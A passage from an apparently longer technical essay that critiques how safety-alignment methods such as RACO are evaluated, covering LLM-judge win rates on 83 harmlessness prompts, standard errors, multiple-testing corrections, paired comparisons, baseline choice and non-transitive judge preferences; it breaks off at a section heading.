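On Qwen3-4B-Base, however, the win rates fit the explanation only against AMoPO, where they rise from 43.37% to 54.21%. RACO beats DPO LW at a weight of 0.2, and its smallest win over DPO LW is at 0.8. If DPO LW had gained extra harmlessness at 0.2, a judge that puts harmlessness first should have favoured it there. Chen and colleagues allow for this by saying that the effect holds against "certain baselines".

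Qwen3-4B-Instruct shows the opposite pattern, with RACO's largest wins at 0.2. The explanation could still hold if most answers from the Instruct models are clearly safe, because the judge may then see little difference in harmlessness and decide on helpfulness instead. That would explain why rivals that gave up helpfulness lost badly at 0.2. On the plots, all the models trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct have average harmlessness scores of roughly 4 to 5, where a score above zero counts as safe, while the scores for Qwen3-4B-Base range from about −0.5 to 3.

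This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, because the same sacrifice of helpfulness would produce a low win rate for RACO on one model and a high one on another, depending on how much the difference in harmlessness affects the judge's verdict. To test the explanation, researchers would need the judge's separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness for the same pairs of answers. If it is right, RACO should lose on harmlessness and win clearly on helpfulness at a weight of 0.2, including on Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

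For Gemma3-4B-Base, RACO's win rate rises with the weight as expected, but it is higher than expected at 0.2, where RACO already wins 57.83% and 66.27% of comparisons. Any extra harmlessness the rivals gained there was not enough to make the judge favor them overall. Average harmlessness scores for this model range from about −1 to 2, so some methods or weights may have produced many dangerous answers. That would give the judge more real differences in safety to reward.

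General competence may also affect the win rate. Chen and colleagues print replies to the message about breaking the brakes on someone's bike, from models trained from Gemma3-4B-Base with w_help at 0.8. One rival's model also advised against it and suggested talking to an adult, but then speculated that the other person might be new to bike maintenance and not know how to fix the brakes. RACO's reply made more sense, so a judge could prefer it even if both replies seemed equally safe.

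### Other explanations

Another possible explanation is that the combined rubric counts helpfulness as well as harmlessness. As w_help rises, RACO's answers could gain usefulness faster than its rivals' do, which could raise its win rate without any relative gain in safety. But helpfulness scores on red-teaming prompts may partly reflect safety. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* reports that, in early experiments, GPT-4 rated safety-trained models as more helpful than people did, and it warns that judging helpfulness on red-teaming prompts can inflate the scores of safe models. The study therefore used its 83 red-teaming prompts only for harmlessness and tested helpfulness on 129 mostly benign prompts. If GPT-5.1 has the same tendency, safe answers earn extra credit under both parts of the combined rubric, and safety counts for even more in its verdicts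 than the instructions suggest.

Another possibility is that the methods turn the same weight into different trade-offs. RACO's correction tends to protect the objective with the smaller weight, which is harmlessness at a w_help of 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2. Clipping reduces this effect without removing it. For example, if w_help is 0.8 and the calculation gives harmlessness a share of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, clipping cuts the harmlessness share to 0.2 and leaves the helpfulness share at 0.3. Harmlessness then has 40% of the total, twice its weight in the training objective.

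The Reddit summary experiments show this kind of protection on Llama 3.1 8B, where RACO was the only method that also improved conciseness with a weight of 0.8 on quality. On safety, RACO should similarly be relatively more helpful than DPO LW at a w_help of 0.2 and relatively more harmless at 0.8, so its harmlessness win rate against DPO LW should rise with the weight. It does for both Gemma models but for neither Qwen model.

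The size of the correction might explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues set c, the constant that controls this size, lowest for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is also the only starting model for which RACO's win rate is lower at 0.8 than at 0.2 against both rivals. Four models that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish a pattern, but it would be easy to test the idea by training one model with several values of c.

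Chen and colleagues' version of AMoPO probably did respond to the user's weight, perhaps more strongly than RACO, even though Liu and colleagues designed AMoPO to choose its own weights. If it had produced nearly the same model at every weight, RACO's harmlessness win rate against it should have fallen as w_help rose, unless gains in helpfulness made up for it. The win rate instead rose for three of the four starting models. On the Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues also found that AMoPO usually improved the objective with the larger weight at the other's expense.

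Some of the movement could also be noise. With 83 prompts, a single verdict changes the win rate by 1.2 percentage points, so the step from 47.59% to 48.80% for Gemma3-4B-Instruct is one extra win. The smaller steps may be due to chance and need no other explanation.

### When a win at 0.8 means the weight had less effect

A user who sets w_help to 0.8 is asking for a model that gives up some harmlessness to be more helpful. If one method's model barely responds to this setting and another's makes the trade as requested, the first will win a harmlessness comparison. Readers may mistake that win for better safety training.

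To show how large this effect can be, we can add a third model, C, to the toy case. C's method is identical to B's except that it moves every weight halfway towards 0.5. A user who asks C's method for a weight of 0.2 gets the model that B's method would give for 0.35, and a user who asks for 0.8 gets the one it would give for 0.65.

| w_help requested | B refuses | C refuses | C against B | B against SFT | C against SFT |
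|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 96% | 49% | 74% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 69% | 64% | 45% | 59% |

C scores 49%, 50% and 64% against B, although B's method can produce every trade-off that C's can. These win rates are close to RACO's against AMoPO on Gemma3-4B-Instruct, which are 45.78%, 47.00% and 63.86%. The example of C shows that a model can win by a large margin at a weight of 0.8, after near-even results at lower weights, even when its method is no better. The similarity doesn't show that RACO works like C.

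One published example from the same starting model shows how this might look. With w_help at 0.8, someone asked for slang terms used to describe adult films. AMoPO's model gave a long list sorted by category, with some warnings. DPO LW's model gave a list with much heavier warnings. RACO's model refused to give a list and instead described how critics and scholars discuss such films. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that RACO preserves harmlessness even when helpfulness has most of the weight. But the request is fairly mild, and a user who wanted 80% of the emphasis on helpfulness might well prefer a list. RACO's reply would probably win under a rubric that puts harmlessness first, even though it would reflect the user's weight the least.

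A more favourable reading is that RACO keeps more harmlessness at 0.8 without losing helpfulness. Chen and colleagues' plots support this, since RACO has the better overall trade-off between the two scores on all four starting models. In the toy case, by contrast, C's models all lie on the same front as B's. RACO's better front is evidence for the method, but it doesn't show whether the RACO model at 0.8 is as helpful as a user who chose that weight would expect, because a method can produce excellent models at moderate weights and still produce none near the helpful end.

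### How to check whether a method follows the weight

*One Model for All* (2026) calls a model controllable if its behaviour varies systematically with users' stated preferences and its outputs are consistent with those preferences. The paper uses the term for a single model that users can steer after training, but the idea applies equally well to a set of models trained at different weights.

*MATO* (2026) runs a similar test with helpfulness and humour as the objectives. It changes the weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, scores the output on each objective and looks at how the results spread out. Methods that rely on training produced smooth, well-spread fronts but generally scored lower. Two methods that work without training, for example by only describing the user's preferences to the model, scored well but had poorly spread fronts. A method can therefore score higher than another and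 still respond less to the weight. Checking this response requires labelling each point on the plot with its weight, as Zhou and colleagues do, because an unlabelled plot shows which trade-offs a method can reach but not which weight produced them.

The two main summary measures in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) don't show directly whether a model's behaviour changes with the weight. The paper calculates how well a method serves each user by applying that user's weights to the scores on the objectives. The first measure is the gap between the best-served and worst-served users, where a smaller gap is better. If a method ignored the weight and always produced a model that scored 50 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, every user's weighted score would be 50 and the gap would be zero, the best possible result. The second measure, the score of the worst-served user, helps to identify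 such a method if other methods do better.

A fixed baseline does show this. In the toy case, B's win rate against the SFT model falls by 29 points between weights of 0.2 and 0.8, while C's falls by about 14. Researchers who have already trained both sets of models would only need more verdicts from the judge to run this comparison.

They could also compare each method's model at 0.2 directly with its model at 0.8. In the toy case, the 0.2 model wins 79% of the time for B and 64% for C. A result near 50% would mean the weight had made little difference to harmlessness on those prompts. For RACO and its two rivals, this would take three comparisons per starting model, with a rubric that covers only harmlessness. The same pairs should also answer ordinary requests, with the judge looking only at helpfulness, because a model that becomes less harmless at 0.8 without becoming more helpful hasn't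 followed the user's weight either.

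## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

On a test of 83 prompts, a win rate must differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Two win rates at different preference weights must differ from each other by about 15 points. The RACO table very probably comes from a test of that size, so many of its differences are too small to interpret individually.

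### The standard error of a win rate

A test uses only some of the prompts it could have used, and another set of equally suitable prompts would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error next to every score.

To calculate it, give each comparison a score of 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average score is the win rate p, with ties counted as half. The variance is the average squared score minus p². A tie has a squared score of only ¼, so if t is the share of ties, the average squared score is p − t/4. With n prompts,

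$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) - t/4}{n}}.$$

Without ties, the standard error is largest at a win rate of 50%. With 83 prompts, that maximum is 0.5/√83, or 5.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 standard errors, or 10.8 points, to each side of the measured win rate. If researchers repeated the test many times with new prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate.

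Ties make the standard error smaller because a tie scores ½, which is close to the average. HC-RLHF's 29 wins, 37 ties and 17 losses against Safe RLHF give a win rate of 57.2% with a standard error of 4.0 points. The standard error would be 5.4 points if the same win rate came from 83 comparisons without ties. The interval runs from 49% to 65%, so the two models could still be equally good. Dropping the ties raises the win rate to 63.0% and the standard error to 7.1 points, because only 46 comparisons remain. The lead over 50% is about 1.8 standard errors either way, so dropping the ties makes the result look stronger without adding evidence.

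These intervals assume that the average score follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for results without ties is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

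For 53 wins out of 83, the Wilson interval is 53.1% to 73.4%, and the ordinary one is 53.5% to 74.2%. The choice makes little difference here because the win rate is about 64%. The simulations covered all success rates from 0% to 100%, and the ordinary interval is worst near the two ends.

### The case for 83 prompts

The RACO test appears to have used 83 prompts, because all 24 percentages in the table are within 0.01 points of a whole or half number of wins out of 83. The possible win rates on 83 prompts are 0.60 points apart, so an unrelated percentage would come that close only about 5% of the time, and 24 matches by chance are almost impossible.

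Chen and colleagues used the 83 Safe RLHF prompts, so the margin near 50% is 10.8 points. A test of 166 prompts without ties could produce the same percentages, with a margin of 7.6 points. The Llama 3.2 3B results of Chittepu and colleagues are also consistent with these 83 prompts. Against Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF won 27.71% of comparisons, tied 55.42% and lost 16.87%, which is 23, 46 and 14 out of 83. If GPT-5.1 judged each RACO pair in both orders, there would be 166 verdicts but still only 83 independent prompts.

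### Which cells differ from a coin toss?

Nine of the 24 win rates are more than 10.8 points from 50%, and RACO wins all nine. None of its six losses is that large. The largest is against AMoPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, where RACO's win rate of 43.37% is 1.2 standard errors below 50%.

With 24 tests at the 5% level, however, about one would look significant even if every pair of models were equally good. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this to at most 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. The margin then grows to 16.9 points, and four win rates are still outside it:

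- 78.92% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct against AMoPO at a w_help of 0.2
- 70.48% for Gemma3-4B-Base against DPO LW at 0.8
- 71.08% and 76.51% for Gemma3-4B-Base against AMoPO at 0.5 and 0.8

Two win rates, both 66.27%, narrowly miss the threshold. Ties shrink the standard error, so these two would pass if about one comparison in twelve were a tie, and all nine would pass if 40% were ties. The table doesn't give the number of ties, so four is a cautious count of the win rates that pass.

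A less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It accepts all nine even without ties. This standard is reasonable for getting a general picture of where RACO does better, but the stricter correction is better for choosing a method based on one particular cell.

### How many prompts would be enough?

Suppose a model's true win rate is 55%. With 83 prompts, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference from 50% only about 15% of the time. To reach significance, the measured win rate would have to be at least 60.8%, a lead of 10.8 points when the true lead is 5. Small tests therefore miss most modest improvements and exaggerate the ones they detect.

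The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test. To detect a lead of δ over 50% with 80% power, the number of prompts must be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1-t)}{4\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a win rate 5 points above 50% with 80% power takes about 780 prompts if there are no ties, or about 430 if 45% of comparisons are ties. Detecting a 5-point difference between two separate win rates takes about 1,570 prompts for each. A test of 83 prompts has 80% power only if the true win rate is at least about 65%.

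Larger tests are feasible. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) evaluated harmlessness on 900 prompts, 300 from each of three datasets. It scored answers instead of reporting win rates, but a win rate on that many prompts would have a margin of error of at most 3.3 points.

### Comparing two weights on the same prompts

Each result has a standard error of up to 5.5 points, so the difference between independent results at two weights has one of up to 7.8, which is the basis for the 15-point requirement. With three weights and eight pairs of starting model and rival, the RACO table contains 24 possible changes between weights. Only three exceed 15 points, all against AMoPO: the fall from 78.92% to 59.03% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the rises from 45.78% and 47.00% to 63.86% for Gemma3-4B-Instruct. When ties are ignored, none of the three remains significant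 after a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests.

The results at different weights aren't independent, though, because the same prompts appear at every weight. Suppose a method wins 60 of 100 comparisons at a w_help of 0.2 and 50 of 100 at 0.8, with no ties. If we treat the two results as independent, the 10-point fall has a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from −4 to 24, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the results for the individual prompts are as follows.

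| | Wins at 0.8 | Loses at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at 0.2 | 48 | 12 |
| Loses at 0.2 | 2 | 38 |

The outcome changed on only 14 prompts, and on 12 of those it changed from a win to a loss. A paired analysis gives each prompt a difference of 1, 0 or −1 and calculates the standard error from those differences:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.14 - 0.10^2}{100}} = 3.6 \text{ points}.$$

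The interval is now 3 to 17, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because the method tends to win on the same prompts at both weights. If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 30 prompts would have changed from a win to a loss and 20 the other way, and the standard error would again be 7.0.

Pairing and averaging can greatly reduce the difference needed for statistical significance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows this with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. Two typical models would have to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. If researchers also averaged over many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

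*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) tested methods on 40 tasks with three random seeds, which are the starting numbers for a program's random choices. It averaged each method's scores over the seeds, then compared methods by pairing their scores on each of the 40 tasks. Averaging over the tasks and comparing only three pairs, one per seed, would have hidden the variation between tasks and made the intervals misleadingly narrow.

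The bootstrap is another way to calculate a paired interval. In the example above, a program would draw 100 prompts from the original 100 with replacement, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would recalculate the difference between the two win rates, then repeat both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The program has to keep both results for a prompt together, or it loses the benefit of pairing. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it gives poor intervals on small tests. It is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as an Elo rating.

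Both methods need the verdict on each prompt at each weight, which a table of percentages doesn't include. Readers of the RACO table therefore have to use the 15-point margin, even though the real one is probably smaller.

### Prompts that resemble each other

The 83 prompts fall into eight harm categories, or about ten per category. If one model is particularly good at refusing requests about crime, it may win most of the crime comparisons together, and ten such prompts then provide less information than ten unrelated ones. With m prompts in each category and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same category, the standard error grows by a factor of about

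$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the margin from 10.8 points to 15.0. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 on three real tests.

Applying this correction to harm categories makes sense if the claim is about kinds of harm that the test doesn't include, because the eight categories are then a small sample of all possible ones. If the claim is about new prompts in the same eight categories, the correction would overstate the uncertainty. Eight groups are also too few to estimate the correction well, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual clustered intervals fail on small tests. A breakdown by category is probably more informative. For Llama 3.2 3B, Chittepu and colleagues report that HC-RLHF did at least as well as Safe RLHF in all eight categories, so its lead doesn't depend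 on a single type of request.

The case for correction is clearer when an evaluation includes several versions of the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses paraphrases, so its bootstrap resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

### New answers and new verdicts

The standard error of a win rate already includes some of the randomness in the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, because each prompt gets its own answers and verdict, and luck in either adds to the spread of scores. Wang divides the total variance into the part that comes from the choice of questions and the part from generating different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, the second part is usually larger.

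Researchers can reduce the second part without finding new prompts, by sampling more answers to each one. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, since that changes the behaviour being measured.

Repeating only one step of the evaluation gives a standard deviation that is much too small to serve as the full uncertainty. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* had GPT-4 judge the same answers three times and presents the results as significance testing. The harmlessness win rates had standard deviations of at most 1.2 points, apart from one of 7.4. These measure how consistently GPT-4 judged the same answers, not whether one model would still be ahead of another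 on new prompts. For example, two strengths of the safety stage scored 79.3% and 80.5%, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between them amounts to a single verdict on 83 prompts, and it is much less reliable than those standard deviations suggest, because the standard error from the choice of prompts is over 4 points for each score.

Changing the judge affects ratings far more than running the same judge again. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three model judges rated 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%. In the safety test and a second application,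 ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included factors such as the choice of judge.

Adding prompts doesn't reduce this error, because the same judge scores all the answers. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings of the prompt would cut the standard error of the safety test by 49%, at nine times the cost. These figures are for ratings of single answers. In a comparison, a judge that is equally strict with both models causes less error, but a preference for one model's style still causes some. Someone who only wants to know what GPT-5.1 would prefer doesn't need the wider intervals.

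Researchers can check for unexpected noise by comparing a model with itself. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test, using two samples from one model. For a win rate, researchers could have the judge compare two sets of answers from the same model. The true win rate is 50%, so a result far outside the margin of error would indicate a problem such as an uncorrected order effect.

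### Training the model again

Each RACO win rate compares two trained models, but a claim about RACO as a method also has to hold for other models that the same method could have produced. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so repeating it with a new seed gives a different model. The variation can be large or small:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs of reinforcement learning. At that level, 16 runs of each method are needed to detect a 5-point gain and about 99 to detect a 2-point gain.
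- *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points over five seeds on a mathematics test.
- *SAEPO* (2026) found 0.2 to 0.6 points over three seeds on an average of six mathematics tests.

None of these studies measured harmlessness win rates, and all three used reinforcement learning, whereas RACO trains directly on preference pairs. The RACO table has no error bars and doesn't report results for separate seeds, so it is unknown how much its win rates would vary with retraining. If retraining added a standard deviation of 0.5 points to a win rate, the 10.8-point margin would hardly change. An added standard deviation of 5 points would increase the margin to about 14.5 points, and only six of the 24 cells would then clearly differ from 50%, before any correction for multiple tests.

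A few extra seeds may not be enough to show that a difference is real. If three seeds all favour the same method, a one-sided sign test still gives a p-value of 0.125, the probability of that result by chance (*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, 2026). In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two training conditions differed by 35.7 points on average over five seeds, but the results varied so much that the p-value was 0.25. Three seeds can still show that a method's results change drastically from run to run.

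Scores also vary with the point at which training stops. Wang tracks two models' scores on a 500-problem software-engineering test during training. A paired analysis of single checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, found a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The average is more reliable than the score of one checkpoint, and much more reliable than the score of the best one.

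### Choosing what to report

Picking the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a method and its rival are equally good at five weights, so the true win rate at each is 50%, and the measured win rates have independent errors with a standard error of 5.5 points. If researchers publish only the highest win rate, it will average 56%, and if they publish the top three, those will average 53%. In practice, the inflation would be somewhat smaller because the weights are tested on the same prompts.

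Chen and colleagues trained at five weights and report win rates for three, but there is little reason to suspect that they picked those three for their results. The three weights are evenly spaced, and the training curves for the Reddit summaries use the same ones. The tuning of c, the constant that sets the size of RACO's correction, is a greater concern. If they chose c by comparing different values on the 83 test prompts, the published win rates would be too high. Choosing c on separate prompts would avoid this.

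*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* shows how to make such a choice fairly. When training became unstable on a larger model, its researchers had to pick a new learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They tested only the baseline method and did not look at the measure they would later use to compare the methods, so neither luck on that measure nor a preference for their own method could affect the choice.

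### What many small differences can show together

RACO's average win rate over all 24 cells is 58.5%. The standard error of that average would be 1.1 points if the cells were independent and 5.5 points, the same as for a single cell, if they were perfectly correlated. The 8.5-point lead over 50% could be chance in the second case, but almost certainly not in the first. The actual standard error is in between, because all the cells share the same prompts and each RACO model appears in two of them. The average differs clearly from 50% as long as the typical correlation between cells is below about 0.6. A higher correlation seems unlikely across four starting models, three weights and two rivals, so the table is fairly good evidence that these RACO models do better overall than the models they were compared with.

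Counting wins also supports this, but win counts are easier to misuse because the cells are not independent. If they were, RACO's 18 wins in 24 cells would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Averaging over the two rivals leaves 12 RACO models, of which 10 are above 50%, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 2%. Averaging over the weights as well leaves four starting models, all above 50%, and the probability rises to 6%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* is similarly cautious with one of its own comparisons, which it ran from three checkpoints of the base model with five seeds each. It averages the results over the checkpoints and counts them as five observations instead of 15.

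The evidence that RACO's win rate rises with the weight is weaker. From a w_help of 0.2 to 0.8, the win rate rises in five of the eight columns and falls in three. The average change is a rise of 3.9 points, which is within its margin of about 5.4 points even if the columns are independent. The four Gemma columns are more consistent, with rises of 7.2, 18.1, 12.7 and 10.2 points. Only one exceeds 15 points, but their average of 12.1 exceeds its margin, which is 7.6 points if all four are independent and 10.8 if the two rivals provide the same information. However, nobody predicted that the trend would appear in Gemma and not in Qwen, and the four columns come from only two starting models. Retraining the Gemma models with new seeds and testing them on new prompts would show whether the trend is real.

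## Does beating one baseline mean beating another?

Beating one baseline does not always mean beating another. RACO won 57.83% of its comparisons with DPO LW but only 43.37% of those with AMoPO when w_help was 0.2 on Qwen3-4B-Base. In 10 of the 12 combinations of starting model and weight in the RACO table, though, RACO either beat both rivals or lost to both. Beating one baseline is some evidence of beating another, but how much depends on the strength of the first baseline and on whether the judge ranks models consistently.

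### Weak baselines

An SFT model without safety training is easy to beat. Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and compared the resulting SFT models with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on overall quality, helpfulness and harmlessness. With ties counted as half a win, both methods beat the SFT models in every comparison, with win rates from 72% to 89%. HC-RLHF's win rates against Safe RLHF were only 55% to 64%. An 87% win rate against such an SFT model is therefore not necessarily more impressive than RACO's 64% against DPO LW, which learned from the same safety data as RACO.

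When the baseline is weak, strong methods also bunch together near the top of the scale, where a small gap implies a larger difference between methods than the same gap near 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one method beats another are its odds of beating the baseline divided by the other's. If two methods beat the baseline 95% and 90% of the time, their odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the first should beat the second 68% of the time. If their win rates are 55% and 50%, also five points apart, the first should beat the second only 55% of the time. On 83 prompts, the gap between 95% and 90% is about four verdicts.

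In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the baseline matters by using each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 750 difficult or creative requests. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. The choice of baseline affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did. The study didn't use safety prompts, but comparisons with an SFT model should also fail to separate the trained models if the SFT model complies with most dangerous requests and every trained model refuses them.

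### Predicting one win rate from two others

Chittepu and colleagues compared all three pairs of models, so their results can test whether the Bradley-Terry prediction holds. On the 83 category prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, HC-RLHF scored 72 out of 83 against the SFT model (86.7%), and Safe RLHF scored 59.5 (71.7%). The predicted odds and win rate of HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF are

$$\frac{72/11}{59.5/23.5} = \frac{6.55}{2.53} = 2.59, \qquad \frac{2.59}{1+2.59} = 72.1\%.$$

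The observed win rate was 57.2%. The table repeats the calculation for the other five sets of results, again with ties as half.

| Starting model and test | HC-RLHF against SFT | Safe RLHF against SFT | HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, category prompts | 86.7% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 87.5% | 79.5% | 64.3% | 64.0% |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 85.0% | 76.0% | 64.2% | 58.0% |
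| Llama, category prompts | 82.5% | 78.3% | 56.7% | 55.4% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 88.0% | 80.0% | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| Llama, harmlessness | 89.0% | 85.5% | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Four of the six predictions are within about two points, one misses by six and one by 15. Chance could explain the largest miss. If the errors in the three win rates were independent, that miss would be about 1.8 standard errors, and at least one of six independent predictions would miss by that much about a third of the time. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the three comparisons share the same prompts.

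Ties are another likely cause. On the category prompts, the judge called a tie in 45% of comparisons between the two Qwen models with safety training, but in only 14% and 35% of their comparisons with the SFT model. Counting each tie as half a win therefore pulls the head-to-head win rate towards 50% more than it pulls the other two. With ties dropped, the predicted win rate is 72.5% and the observed rate is 63.0%, a gap of only 0.7 standard errors. The order in which the judge sees the answers may have a similar effect, since it is most likely to decide a comparison when the answers are close in quality.

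Noise and ties seem enough to explain this gap, but one strength score per model may also be too simple. The SFT model probably loses many comparisons because its answers are harmful, whereas two safe answers differ mainly in usefulness and detail. HC-RLHF could be much better than Safe RLHF at avoiding harmful answers but only slightly better at writing useful ones.

### When preferences form a cycle

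A single strength score can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Preferences like these are called non-transitive. They can arise even if the judge ranks the answers to each prompt consistently, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | What decides the verdict | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How to build a weapon | Harm | A, B, C |
| What the law allows in self-defence | Usefulness | B, C, A |
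| How to deal with a rude neighbour | Detail | C, A, B |

Suppose we compare three models, A, B and C, on three prompts. A beats B on the first and third prompts, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. The model that looks best depends on the fixed baseline. C looks best against A, A against B, and B against C. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although every actual win rate is 67% or 33%.

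This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with prompts in place of voters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle can occur with three voters, or with five or more.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair of models on every request, twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences and counted averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. They also looked more closely at four sets of three models, and found that the judge's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of requests when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23% for every set.

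Most of these cases were not full cycles. The count includes requests on which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines this kind of inconsistency separately. Without the range for ties, Xu and colleagues found inconsistent preferences on at most 2.9% of requests with either judge.

Xu and colleagues found no cycle among any three models when they averaged over all the requests. In a version with random order and a single verdict per comparison, they found one: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Even with both orders, some win rates were slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level at 50%, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%. Xu and colleagues present this four-point miss as a notable case, which is another reason to suspect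 that the 15-point miss on 83 prompts is largely noise.

The baseline still had a large effect on rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using a different model as the fixed baseline each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Some of this instability is probably noise too, since a few verdicts can swap the positions of two nearly equal models.

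### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. After a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 82.1% to 86.3%. The full tournament requires many comparisons between models, 190 for 20 models. A variant matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar estimated strength, so adding one to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five comparisons instead of 20, with nearly the same accuracy.

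The improvement probably comes more from the extra opponents and verdicts than from the Bradley-Terry model. If every pair of models is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks the models by total wins. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) compared Bradley-Terry scores with plain win rates on eight summarisation systems, using four judges. For every judge, the two methods agreed equally well with human rankings. Methods designed to repair cycles did no better overall.

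Changing the judge's instructions is less promising. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced the number of requests with inconsistent verdicts on three similar models only from 68 to 64. Asking for reasons before the verdict made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses, but raised the number to 153. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges.

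A paper that introduces one new method may not need to compare every pair of methods. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the new method directly with its obvious alternatives, as Chen and colleagues do with RACO, and drawing no conclusions about the other pairs. The RACO table doesn't directly compare DPO LW with AMoPO. For w_help at 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that DPO LW would beat AMoPO 68% of the time on Qwen3-4B-Instruct but only 36% of the time on Qwen3-4B-Base. Checking each prediction would take 83 more pairs of answers. For up to three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more comparisons than testing all three against an outside baseline.

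### Why safety comparisons may be prone to cycles

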